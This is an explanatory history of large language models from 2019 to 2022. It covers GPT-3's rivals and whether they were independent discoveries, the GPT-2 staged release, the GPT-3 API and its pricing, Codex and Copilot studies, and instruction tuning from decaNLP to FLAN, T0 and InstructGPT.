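By the time Google announced PaLM, companies in China, South Korea, Israel, Britain and the United States had all described language models at least as large as GPT-3. Other groups may have been going to build a model like GPT-3 even without OpenAI, or OpenAI may have shown them what to build. If several groups were about to build such a model anyway, OpenAI's willingness to pay for one didn't make it appear much sooner.

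| Model | Developer and country | Announced | Parameters | Months after GPT-3 | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft, US | February 2020 | 17 billion | 4 before | Private demonstration |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, US | May 2020 | 175 billion | 0 | API |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, China | April 2021 | 207 billion | 11 | Smaller versions only |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | 204 billion | 12 | Naver's own services, later a developer platform |
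| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | August 2021 | 178 billion | 14 | API |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia, US | October 2021 | 530 billion | 16 | Not released |
| Gopher | DeepMind, UK | December 2021 | 280 billion | 18 | Not released |
| PaLM | Google, US | April 2022 | 540 billion | 22 | Not released |
| OPT-175B | Meta, US | May 2022 | 175 billion | 23 | Download for approved researchers |
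| BLOOM | BigScience, an international project led from France | July 2022 | 176 billion | 25 | Free download |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI, China | August 2022 | 130 billion | 26 | Download on application |

The months are rounded and counted from 28 May 2020, when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Parameter counts can make a model look better than it is. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, but its developers trained it with only about a sixth of the compute, and it was probably worse by a clear margin.

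### When several people find the same thing

Multiple discovery happens when people reach the same result without learning it from one another. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for patents on the telephone on the same day, as the legal scholar Mark Lemley recounts in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. Without Bell, we would still have had the telephone. When several groups independently make the same discovery, what they needed was probably already available, and removing any one group would have made little difference.

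The sociologist Robert Merton thought it was normal for several people to make the same discovery independently, which he called a "multiple". His hypothesis, quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014), was that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception requiring distinctive explanation". Merton (1963) listed inventors, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists among those who had pointed out multiples over the previous century and a half.

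But a list of famous cases shows only that multiple discovery happens. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that also count the discoveries made only once. In structural biology, where nearly every team deposits its results in a shared database before publication, 2.9 percent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar rate of about 2.5 percent per project. If an idea has a chance p of being found in any given year, the chance that nobody finds it in twenty years is

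(1 − p)²⁰

which is 54 percent for p = 0.03. So an average paper, if its authors had abandoned it, might well have stayed unwritten for decades.

GPT-3 was not an average paper, and Clancy's evidence suggests that ideas which look important in advance attract far more people. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent a year, the chance of twenty years without a discovery falls to 12 percent. The ideas most easily lost are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. GPT-3 is hard to classify, because in 2019 a very large language model looked important to OpenAI but not especially so to most language researchers.

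Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, defend Merton with citation data. They took 12,564 influential papers that had displaced an earlier one, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the old. They counted papers as multiples if they had displaced the same predecessor, as Alonzo Church's and Alan Turing's papers both displaced Kurt Gödel's. Some predecessors had many more successors than a model of independent, random discoveries predicts. Li, Lin and Wu conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. However, their method doesn't show whether the researchers behind the successors knew of one another's work, which is also the difficulty with GPT-3's rivals.

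### Ben Cottier's case studies

In late 2022 Ben Cottier tried to settle the matter for language models in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3, and surveyed others briefly. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text from left to right and had taken at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's total.

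By that standard, DeepMind was the first to catch up. It finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not disclose this for another year. Most of the other rivals came from what Cottier calls incremental research, in which developers took a known method and changed something, such as the language of the training text, the tokenizer or the size. They had good reasons to do this. A Korean company has more use for a model that writes good Korean than for a second GPT-3, and researchers get little credit for repeating somebody else's experiment.

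Only two groups set out to copy GPT-3. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, ran short of chips and stopped at 20 billion parameters. Meta published OPT-175B 23 months after GPT-3. Cottier estimated what OPT-175B took to build, compared with GPT-3. He thought each range in brackets was 90 percent likely to contain the true figure.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
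| All computing, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

His central figure for GPT-3's final run is a little above the earlier estimate from rental prices, which falls within his range.

Cottier counted OPT-175B as a successful replication of GPT-3 because its average accuracy on 14 benchmarks was only about 2 percent lower. He later noted that the model was very likely significantly worse overall. If so, copying GPT-3 was harder than the 23-month figure suggests, since Meta didn't quite match it even with a published design, better chips and two years of other people's experience.

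### Money, code and publicity

The cost of computing was the main obstacle for most would-be rivals. In Cottier's model of an average project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries. Skill could replace some of the money. A leading laboratory might have copied GPT-3 by May 2022 with a total computing budget of about $2 million, because it would have wasted little. Four people with two years' relevant experience between them could have done it with $10 million, which would have covered their mistakes. These are rough guesses from a simple model, but they explain why universities did not produce a GPT-3 on their own, since few academic groups had $10 million to spend on one program.

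Some groups found sponsors. CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its new hardware, gave EleutherAI free computing. French research agencies provided computing worth about €3 million for BLOOM.

Published work also helped. Brown and colleagues had described GPT-3's design, and Cottier thought no major algorithmic insight was left to find after that. Developers could also download software for splitting a model across chips, such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM, whose code Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all used.

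Even so, Cottier ranked publicity as the biggest help, ahead of sponsored computing and shared software. OpenAI had deliberately made the GPT-3 paper dull and published it without a blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 percent of their eventual peak until 11 July 2020, six weeks after the paper came out, then rose sharply as people with early access posted examples of it writing working code. Cottier's ranking is a judgement, and he was unsure whether the excitement changed any particular laboratory's plans. But the ranking fits what he found at Google and DeepMind, which already had the chips, data and engineers but, in his view, lacked a conviction that scaling up language models would be so useful.

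### What Meta's engineers wrote down

Meta published more than a hundred pages of its engineers' working notes along with OPT-175B. Most companies would keep such notes private, and these contain very little about ideas.

The team first tried training settings from Meta's own earlier models. Training kept becoming unstable, so the team switched to settings published for GPT-3 and for Nvidia's models, partly because they had apparently worked at this size before. Even then the loss sometimes shot up. When this happened, the engineers would go back to a saved copy of the model, lower the learning rate and try again. They also tried a simpler optimiser, but progress stalled and they changed it back.

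Hardware caused more trouble than mathematics. Around Thanksgiving 2021, the team reported that it had restarted the run more than 40 times since mid-November, mostly because of faulty machines. A replacement could take hours to arrive and sometimes turned out to be the same faulty machine. Over two months, the engineers swapped out more than 100 machines and ended up writing their own tools to test each one before it rejoined the run.

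Even with OpenAI's paper, Meta had to do this engineering itself. But the notes also show that Meta got from OpenAI a set of numbers to fall back on and the knowledge that such a run could succeed, which must have helped a lot by the fortieth restart. Without GPT-3 as a precedent, a team might reasonably have concluded that 175 billion parameters was too many.

### What was already under way

The case for independence rests partly on work published before GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. Between September 2019 and February 2020, the largest published model doubled in size, from Nvidia's to Turing-NLG, and OpenAI published its scaling laws. Other labs could already see that models were likely to keep growing.

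Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind started scaling up language models soon after Irving arrived in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". This is the best evidence of parallel work, but it doesn't quite show independent work, because Irving had come from OpenAI. A senior member of OpenAI told the researcher Toby Shevlane that it was nerve-racking to hold back the GPT-3 paper when somebody else might publish first.

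Almost a year passed after the GPT-3 paper before anyone announced a model of similar size. At least eleven then appeared in about sixteen months, counting the nine in the table and two from the Chinese companies Inspur and Baidu. Judging by Meta's 78 days, a year was ample time to build such a model from scratch after reading the GPT-3 paper. Cottier concluded that most of these projects probably began after GPT-3 and that multiple discovery played no significant part.

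A cluster of releases is weaker evidence of imitation than it seems, because hardware and software were improving at the same time. Nvidia's A100 chip came out in the same month as the GPT-3 paper and could be up to six times as efficient as the V100 for training large models. Better public software for very large models followed in April 2021. More efficient chips and better software would have led to some cluster of large models around 2021 even without OpenAI.

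The models' sizes and the amount of data they were trained on are stronger evidence of influence. Jurassic-1 and BLOOM are both within 2 percent of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, which is hard to attribute to chance, since nothing in the theory favors that number. Several rivals were also trained on close to GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, which DeepMind's Chinchilla later showed was far too few for models so large. Groups can reach the same right answer independently, but when they make the same mistake, one has usually seen the other's work or both have used the same source. Here that source may have been OpenAI's scaling laws rather than GPT-3, and some developers may have wanted a fair comparison with GPT-3. Either way, OpenAI's papers influenced what they built.

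### How much sooner did the rivals come?

We can't infer from the seven-month lag between GPT-3 and Gopher how much GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's work. GPT-3 brought Gopher forward by one month if DeepMind would otherwise have finished it in January 2021, and by eighteen months if DeepMind would otherwise have finished it in June 2022. The measured lag is seven months in both cases.

The gap is seven months only if measured from GPT-3's publication to the end of the later model's training. The two publications were 18 months apart. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would mean the two models finished training about 14 months apart.

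Cottier tried to estimate the missing quantity. He first asked how early GPT-3 was, given what people could have expected in spring 2020. The average trend in training compute put a model of its size 25 months later than its actual date, the upper range of the trend put it 2 months later, and a researcher he consulted suggested about 12. He weighted these by how much he trusted them:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

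He then lowered the figure, partly because a former Google engineer, Iulia Turc, had found GPT-3 impressive but not surprising. His final guess was that GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work by six months, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 18. The estimate depends heavily on the weights because the inputs range from 2 to 25, and he knew almost nothing about what either laboratory had been planning.

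Dated plans would be much better evidence. If DeepMind or Google had reserved chips for a model with over 100 billion parameters before 28 May 2020, GPT-3 can't have made much difference to that model. If their planned model sizes jumped in July 2020, when demonstrations of GPT-3 spread, imitation would be hard to deny. Such records presumably exist, and they sometimes become public, as Microsoft's emails about OpenAI did through a lawsuit.

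Groups that cannot read one another's work provide another kind of evidence. Clancy reports that during the First World War, scientists on opposite sides largely stopped citing each other and their research topics drifted apart. No AI laboratory was that isolated in 2020. The nearest equivalent is the period when OpenAI had GPT-3 and nobody outside knew, which lasted seven months if Cottier's guess about its training is right. The largest model anyone else announced then was Turing-NLG, a tenth the size of GPT-3, although Google and Microsoft could both have afforded a much larger one.

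That counts against the view that several GPT-3s were about to appear in spring 2020, but it doesn't show that another would have taken long. If Cottier's six months means that somebody else had an even chance of building such a model by then, the chance within a year is 75 percent. If an even chance took 18 months, the slow end of his range, the chance within a year is still 37 percent, many times the rate for an ordinary scientific paper. OpenAI probably sped the field up by between a few months and a year and a half, mainly by paying for a very large model before its rivals were convinced that they should.

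## Selling access before ChatGPT: the GPT-3 API, Codex and GitHub Copilot

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, its best language model, on 14 February 2019, it at first released only a version with a twelfth of the parameters and withheld the full model, the training code and the training text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that it did so because people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI knew that other researchers could build the same thing, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

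### GPT-2 in four stages

The small GPT-2 model had 124 million parameters. OpenAI released a model with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. By August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had released a full-size model.

Outside researchers tested the risks of GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August that, in research at Cornell University, 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist presumably would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

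OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but judged it not good enough to use alone. Suppose one article in a hundred is machine-written and the detector also correctly identifies about 95 percent of human-written articles. Out of 10,000 articles, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so more than four in five of the flagged articles would be human-written.

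In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The full model had only just come out, so this is mostly evidence about the 774-million-parameter version, which had been public for three months and which readers found almost as credible (6.72 out of 10, against 6.91 for the full model). The fear of misuse looks exaggerated for 2019, although OpenAI admitted that it could not know about every threat.

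### The API of June 2020

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and sold access to it. It opened the API on 11 June 2020 as a private test. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the model: it needed the income, few outsiders could afford to run anything so large, and it could cut off a customer who misused the API but could not take back a model that people had already downloaded.

According to VentureBeat, access was free for the first two months and limited to customers OpenAI considered qualified. Early testers included Reddit, the study service Quizlet and Replika, which makes a chatbot companion. By September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications and had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

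OpenAI began charging on 1 October. The Next Web listed a free trial of 100,000 tokens and a $100 monthly plan for 2 million tokens, with each further thousand costing 8 cents. By summer 2022, the largest standard model, Davinci, cost 6 cents per thousand tokens, and OpenAI (2022) cut that to 2 cents on 1 September.

Customers wrote prompts, often with a few solved examples, and built products around the output. One company used GPT-3 to summarise customer complaints, and another used it to write dialogue for a character in a virtual-reality story. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) counted more than 300 applications in March, producing 4.5 billion words a day. Many of the developers had no conventional background in software or AI.

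Every application needed OpenAI's approval before it went live. Reviewers asked who would use it and how risky it was. They also asked how open-ended it was, because a product that lets anyone generate any text is the easiest kind to misuse. They could require rate limits, identity checks or human approval of the output. OpenAI also ran a filter that classified text as safe, sensitive or unsafe, and deliberately set it to flag too much.

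OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021. Developers in supported countries could then sign up and experiment immediately, but OpenAI still reviewed finished applications (OpenAI, 2021). According to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company dropped the approval requirement on 25 October 2022 and the requirement to register applications on 9 November, three weeks before the release of ChatGPT.

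### A question that brings back more questions

A bare question is an ambiguous text to continue. Take this invented example. A user types:

What is the capital of Peru?

The original GPT-3 might have continued:

What is the capital of Chile? What is the capital of Bolivia? Name two countries that border Ecuador.

The prediction is sound, because on the web that first line might come from a page of answers or from a geography worksheet. If six in ten such pages were worksheets, a good predictor would write another question about six times in ten, even if it could easily have answered "Lima".

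Few-shot prompting solved this problem. When a prompt begins with a question about France and its answer, Paris, the most likely continuation is the name of a city. Application developers could hide such examples from their customers, but anyone who typed directly into GPT-3 had to know to include them.

### Codex and the 164 problems

GPT-3 could write simple programs, although OpenAI had not set out to teach it programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a set of GPT models that OpenAI trained on code. OpenAI collected Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and kept 159 gigabytes after filtering. It then trained models with up to 12 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of this code.

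"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", the 2021 paper on Codex, reported that starting from a model already trained on English text surprisingly gave no better final result than starting from random parameters, though it got there faster. The paper suggested that there was so much code to train on that the earlier training made no difference in the end.

Chen and colleagues tested programs by running them. Earlier tests had often scored a program by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, which is a poor measure because two programs can look alike and do different things. Their test, HumanEval, has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 automatic checks each, and a program counts as correct only if it passes every check for its problem. They wrote the problems by hand because the training data came from GitHub, which already contained solutions to existing problems.

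In one problem, Codex had to write code that adds up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. For 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, since programmers count positions from zero. Codex got this right in about 17 percent of its attempts.

The researchers also measured how often at least one of k attempts would succeed. They generated n = 200 programs for each problem, counted the number c that were correct, and calculated

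pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs are wrong. With 34 correct programs out of 200, as for a problem Codex solves 17 percent of the time, the chance of success is 17 percent with one attempt and 85 percent with ten. The final score is the average over all the problems.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 100 attempts |
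|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0% | Not given |
| GPT-J, an open model with some code in its training text | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S, trained further on correct short functions | 37.7% | 77.5% |

(The paper's summary gives 70.2 percent for Codex within 100 attempts.)

The scores in the second column make the models look slightly better than they are, because finding the one good program among a hundred requires a set of checks. When the researchers had no checks and chose the program that Codex-S gave the highest average probability per token, it was right 44.5 percent of the time.

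Codex handled long instructions badly. Each extra step in a chain of simple operations cut its success rate by a factor of two or three, whereas a person who can do two steps can usually do five. Codex also wrote worse code than it was capable of when the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt told it to write correct code, and this gap grew with the size of the model. Buggy code is usually followed by more buggy code, and a bigger model could match that pattern better, even though the user wanted correct code.

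### Copilot and the trial with 95 programmers

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, put a production version of Codex into Copilot, a tool that suggests the next line or whole function as a programmer types. A company had already built a code completer on GPT-2 by July 2019. A limited preview of Copilot opened in June 2021, according to CIO Dive, and general sales began a year later at $10 a month. GitHub (2022) reported that more than 1.2 million developers had used the preview by then, and that Copilot was writing nearly 40 percent of the code in popular languages such as Python, in files where they had switched it on. A month later, Microsoft reported more than 400,000 subscribers.

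Even if Copilot writes a large share of the code, it may not save much time, because programmers must also read and correct its suggestions. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested whether it saves time in an experiment in May and June 2022. They hired 95 freelance programmers and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript that passed twelve automatic checks, which they could see but not change. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Both groups could search the internet as usual.

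Participants with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a saving of 55.8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 21 to 89 percent. Copilot users were also seven percentage points more likely to finish, but a gap that small could easily be chance in a trial of this size. Afterwards, both groups estimated the time saving at about 35 percent.

The random assignment is strong evidence that Copilot helped with this task, but the size of the saving is less certain. The averages cover only people who finished, and about a quarter of the 95 did not. The researchers did not check the quality of the code beyond the twelve tests, and three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub. The task was also close to ideal for Codex, because it was a small, self-contained program that thousands of people had written before. *How much does AI impact development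 speed?*, a 2024 randomized trial inside a company, found developers about 21 percent faster with AI. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of such research, every study extending the work to a broader population has found a smaller effect than GitHub's, and the largest field experiment found roughly half.

Even a fifth would be worth far more than $10 a month to most employers. By mid-2022, OpenAI's technology therefore had paying customers and a measurable use.

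### What ChatGPT inherited

The revenue was useful but probably modest. If a token averages three quarters of a word, 4.5 billion words a day is 6 billion tokens. At the prices of early August 2022, that would bring in about $130 million a year if Davinci generated all of it, and $13 million if Curie, the next model down, did. This estimate ignores discounts and the prompts, which OpenAI also charged for. But OpenAI was still aiming for $100 million in revenue in 2022, so the true figure was presumably well below $130 million. Copilot's 400,000 subscribers would have paid at most $48 million a year at the monthly price, and that money went to GitHub.

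The API also gave OpenAI a large collection of requests that people had made for their own purposes, which would have been hard to buy. OpenAI later used some of these requests to train InstructGPT. Researchers inventing prompts would probably have written too many quiz questions and too few customer complaints.

Serving paying customers for two years forced OpenAI to learn how to run a large model around the clock. OpenAI cut Davinci's price by two thirds, which suggests that the model had become much cheaper to run, though the company may also have cut the price to win business. When OpenAI stopped registering applications in November 2022, it said it would rely on automated and manual monitoring to catch abuse. A free public chatbot would need the same kind of system.

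Codex's contribution is harder to trace. OpenAI could reuse the code collection, filters and tests it had built for Codex when it added code to GPT-3.5's training data.

### Why so few people typed into GPT-3

The public could use a language model through a free text box on the web before ChatGPT. In May 2019 a developer named Adam King put the released versions of GPT-2 on a website, TalktoTransformer.com, where people could try them. From November 2021 anyone in a supported country could sign up for OpenAI's API and type into its Playground, a web page for trying out prompts. But the Playground was a tool for developers, and OpenAI charged for tokens after the free trial.

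Chatbots were expensive to run on the API because the model had no memory between requests, so each request had to include the whole conversation so far. If each message and its reply came to 200 tokens, the first exchange used 200, the second 400 and the tenth 2,000, for a total of 11,000. Those ten exchanges cost 66 cents on Davinci before September 2022 and 22 cents afterwards. Even at the lower price, a company running a free chatbot with a million such conversations a day would have owed OpenAI $220,000 daily. OpenAI's own costs may have been lower, but few start-ups could have paid that bill without charging their users.

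OpenAI also discouraged developers from building open-ended chatbots. In *Safety guidance*, an undated thread on its developer forum, someone who appears to be an employee wrote that they were "a disallowed use case". Other users quoted rules under which OpenAI occasionally approved social chatbots that kept strictly to a few topics. The answer in *Is it allowed if I use the API* mentions people becoming attached to the chatbot, misusing it or asking it for medical and legal advice.

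The programmer Jason Rohrer came into conflict with these rules over Project December, a website where people could chat with characters played by GPT-3. One man used it to imitate his dead fiancée. In September 2021, Futurism reported, OpenAI told Rohrer to restrict the site or close it.

The caution had some basis. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, another forum thread, a developer describes building a general-knowledge chatbot on GPT-3 without the content filter. It answered very well when asked what to see in Hawaii, but it said every time that using a certain racist word was not racist.

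In 2020 the model itself was probably the main obstacle to a general chatbot for the public, because most people who typed a plain question into GPT-3 would have been puzzled by the reply and left. That explanation is weaker after January 2021, when the API began to offer models tuned to follow instructions. From then on, OpenAI's rules and the price per token did more than the model's limitations to prevent such a chatbot, and OpenAI could change both.

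## Instruction tuning: from many tasks in one model to following requests

The tuned models that OpenAI added to its API in January 2021 had learned from example requests and good responses to them. Other researchers were approaching the same result while trying to build a single model for all the tasks in their benchmarks. They found that a model trained on many tasks described in words could sometimes do a task it had not been trained on. Google researchers later named this kind of training instruction tuning.

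Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, instruction tuning gives the model M a description of the task, I, along with the input x. From these the model must produce the right output y:

M(I, x) = y

The test is whether the model still gets y right when I describes a task that was missing from its training.

### Ten tasks as questions

In June 2018, the same month as GPT-1, *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues) presented ten tasks as questions about a text. Its benchmark, decaNLP, included translation, summarising and turning a request into a database query. For a film review, the question ended "Is this review negative or positive?" (*Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, 2022).

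The software company Salesforce built one network from LSTMs and attention and trained it on all ten tasks. At each step, the network could copy a word from the text or the question, or choose one from a fixed vocabulary. Its ten scores added up to 572 out of 1,000, against 586 for ten separate networks of the same design. The totals were close, but the single network was much worse at translation, scoring 13.7 BLEU against the separate network's 25.5.

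The network did only slightly worse when the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" in the question with "happy" and "angry", because it had learned to copy its answer from the question. It also classified 82 percent of a set of Amazon reviews correctly without training on any Amazon reviews. But the task was still judging reviews, and the network had no pretrained language model to draw on for tasks less like those it had trained on.

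*UnifiedQA* (Khashabi, Min and colleagues, 2020) trained one model to answer questions in four formats: copying an answer from a passage, writing one freely, choosing from a list, and answering yes or no. The team started from the largest version of Google's T5. T5's developers had found that one model trained on many tasks often did worse than a separate model for each, so Khashabi and colleagues kept to question answering. The input didn't name the format, so the model had to infer it from the question.

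After training on eight datasets, UnifiedQA did about as well as separate models trained on each. On 12 datasets left out of its training, it averaged 60.7 points, compared with 45.8 for the best version trained on a single format, though all 12 used formats that were in its training data. When the researchers left the only yes/no dataset out of training, the score on that dataset fell from 90 percent to 8. Guessing yes or no would have got about half the answers right, so the model must usually have written something else.

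### Instructions written for people

Researchers build many benchmarks by paying crowdworkers to write or label examples online, and these workers need instructions. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected the instructions behind nine datasets and divided them into 61 small tasks. The resulting dataset, Natural Instructions, gives each task a definition, a list of things to avoid, and good and bad examples with explanations. People who followed these instructions got more than 96 percent of a sample right.

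The researchers tuned BART, an encoder-decoder with only 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. Instructions raised its score from 13 to 32 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answers. Training on more tasks helped only when the model was given the instructions. In classification, adding the task definition to a one-sentence prompt raised the score from 7 to 50, presumably because a short prompt seldom defines the labels.

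With the same full instructions, GPT-3 scored 24, less than BART, a model a thousandth of its size, because the bad examples lowered its score. Once Mishra and colleagues removed them, GPT-3 scored 44 and BART 35. They used a version of GPT-3 called "davinci-instruct", which OpenAI had probably already tuned to follow instructions. Both models were far below the average of 66 that BART reached when trained on each task separately.

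### One film review, three instructions

Two larger projects followed in autumn 2021, FLAN at Google and T0 at BigScience, which later built BLOOM. Both took existing datasets and wrote the instructions afterwards, as templates with gaps for the data. Take an invented row from a sentiment dataset, with the review "The plot drags, but the two leads are a joy" and the label "positive". Three templates could turn it into these training examples:

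| Input | Output the model should learn |
|---|---|
| The plot drags, but the two leads are a joy. Is this review positive or negative? Options: positive, negative | positive |
| A friend reads this about a film: "The plot drags, but the two leads are a joy." Is the writer recommending it? Options: yes, no | yes |
| Write a positive review of a film. | The plot drags, but the two leads are a joy. |

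The second template asks for the same judgement in different words, so the model can't rely on one phrase. The third reverses the task. The FLAN team wrote ten templates for each dataset, including up to three reversed ones. They listed the answer options because a model otherwise divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "good", "favourable" and "positive".

### FLAN

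FLAN started from the 137-billion-parameter language model that Google also tuned for conversation to make LaMDA, its unreleased chatbot. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups by type of task. To test the model on entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), they removed every entailment dataset from the training mix, along with every paraphrase dataset, because the two tasks are similar. They repeated this with a new model for each group they tested. This was a stricter test than UnifiedQA's, in which only the datasets were new.

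With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On ten of them, it did so even when GPT-3 was given examples. These counts slightly overstate FLAN's advantage because they use whichever prompt template did best on separate development data. The two models also had different pretraining, so FLAN's own base model is a better comparison. Tuning improved that model on most datasets, but on only three of seven tasks that amounted to finishing a sentence or paragraph. Language models are already trained to do this, so an instruction adds little.

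Wei and colleagues also checked whether the instructions themselves mattered. They tuned one version of the model on bare inputs and outputs, and another with only the name of the task and dataset in front of each input. Both did much worse on unseen tasks than the version tuned with instructions.

The team tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Surprisingly, tuning made the two largest better at unseen tasks and the three smallest worse. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning around 40 training tasks had used up the small models' capacity, while the large ones had room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

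The tuning itself was cheap. It ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is

6 × 137 × 10⁹ × 246 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

which is less than a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3. It took 60 hours on 64 of Google's chips and would have cost roughly $6,000 to $12,000 at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

### T0 and the small-model puzzle

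A month after FLAN, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that an 11-billion-parameter model could also learn to do tasks it had not been tuned on. They started from a version of T5 that Google had trained further on next-token prediction. They held out four types of task, including entailment and identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses. The tuned model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with a sixteenth of the parameters. Even a 3-billion-parameter version improved with tuning, although FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model had got worse.

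Sanh and colleagues offered two explanations. T0 was an encoder-decoder that had first learned to fill in missing text, whereas FLAN was decoder-only. T0's prompts were also more varied, with contributions from 36 people at 24 institutions. In one, an administrator of the question-and-answer site Quora asks whether two posts can be merged. Training on an average of 5.7 prompts per dataset instead of one improved T0's typical score on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets, while extra templates had made hardly any difference to FLAN.

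The two projects differed in too many ways to settle the matter, but the first explanation has more support. BART, also an encoder-decoder trained to repair damaged text, improved too, though it was far smaller than either project's model. In the controlled comparison of designs by Wang and colleagues in 2022, encoder-decoders trained to predict missing words performed best after this kind of tuning. FLAN's result is therefore better read as a limitation of small GPT-style models than as a minimum size for instruction tuning.

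T0 also seemed less sensitive to wording than GPT-3. When the team gave GPT-3 ten versions of one entailment prompt, it did little better than guessing on nine of them. But on a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage, T0 scored 34 percent with instructions and 58 percent without them, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that instructions don't help with text completion.

### What OpenAI's customers asked for

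All these projects measured success on academic tasks. OpenAI had a record of what people typed when they could ask for anything. Its contractors sorted those requests by type for the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The examples below paraphrase fictional requests that OpenAI's researchers modelled on real ones.

| Type of request | Share | Example |
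|---|---|---|
| Writing something new | 45.6% | A story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach |
| Open question | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Ten science fiction books to read next |
| Chat | 8.4% | A conversation with a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | A formal text made more light-hearted |
| Summarising | 4.2% | A text summarised for a second-grade pupil |
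| Classification | 3.5% | A rating of how sarcastic somebody is being |
| Question about a supplied text | 2.6% | The moral of a short story |
| Extraction | 1.9% | All the place names in an article |
| Other | 3.5% | An unfinished sentence |

Among requests from people trying early InstructGPT models in OpenAI's Playground, writing and brainstorming made up 57 percent. Classification and question answering, the staples of academic benchmarks, made up only about 18 percent. Benchmark designers had good reason to avoid writing and brainstorming, because a program can check a label much more easily than it can judge the quality of a story. The sample excluded requests from finished applications, so it isn't typical of all OpenAI's business.

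OpenAI then tested how much the difference mattered by fine-tuning the full-size GPT-3 on FLAN's data and, separately, on T0's, using almost 900,000 examples each time. Its contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to customers' requests over the FLAN version's 78 percent of the time and over the T0 version's 79 percent of the time. Both versions did better than plain GPT-3, but only about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt.

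InstructGPT had also gone through reinforcement learning, so those figures don't isolate the effect of the data. Another OpenAI comparison comes closer. It used a version of GPT-3 tuned only on about 13,000 requests with answers written by contractors, the same basic method as FLAN's and T0's. This model had about one seventieth as many examples, but they were better suited to training an assistant. Judges preferred the FLAN version to it only 30 percent of the time, and the T0 version 27 percent.

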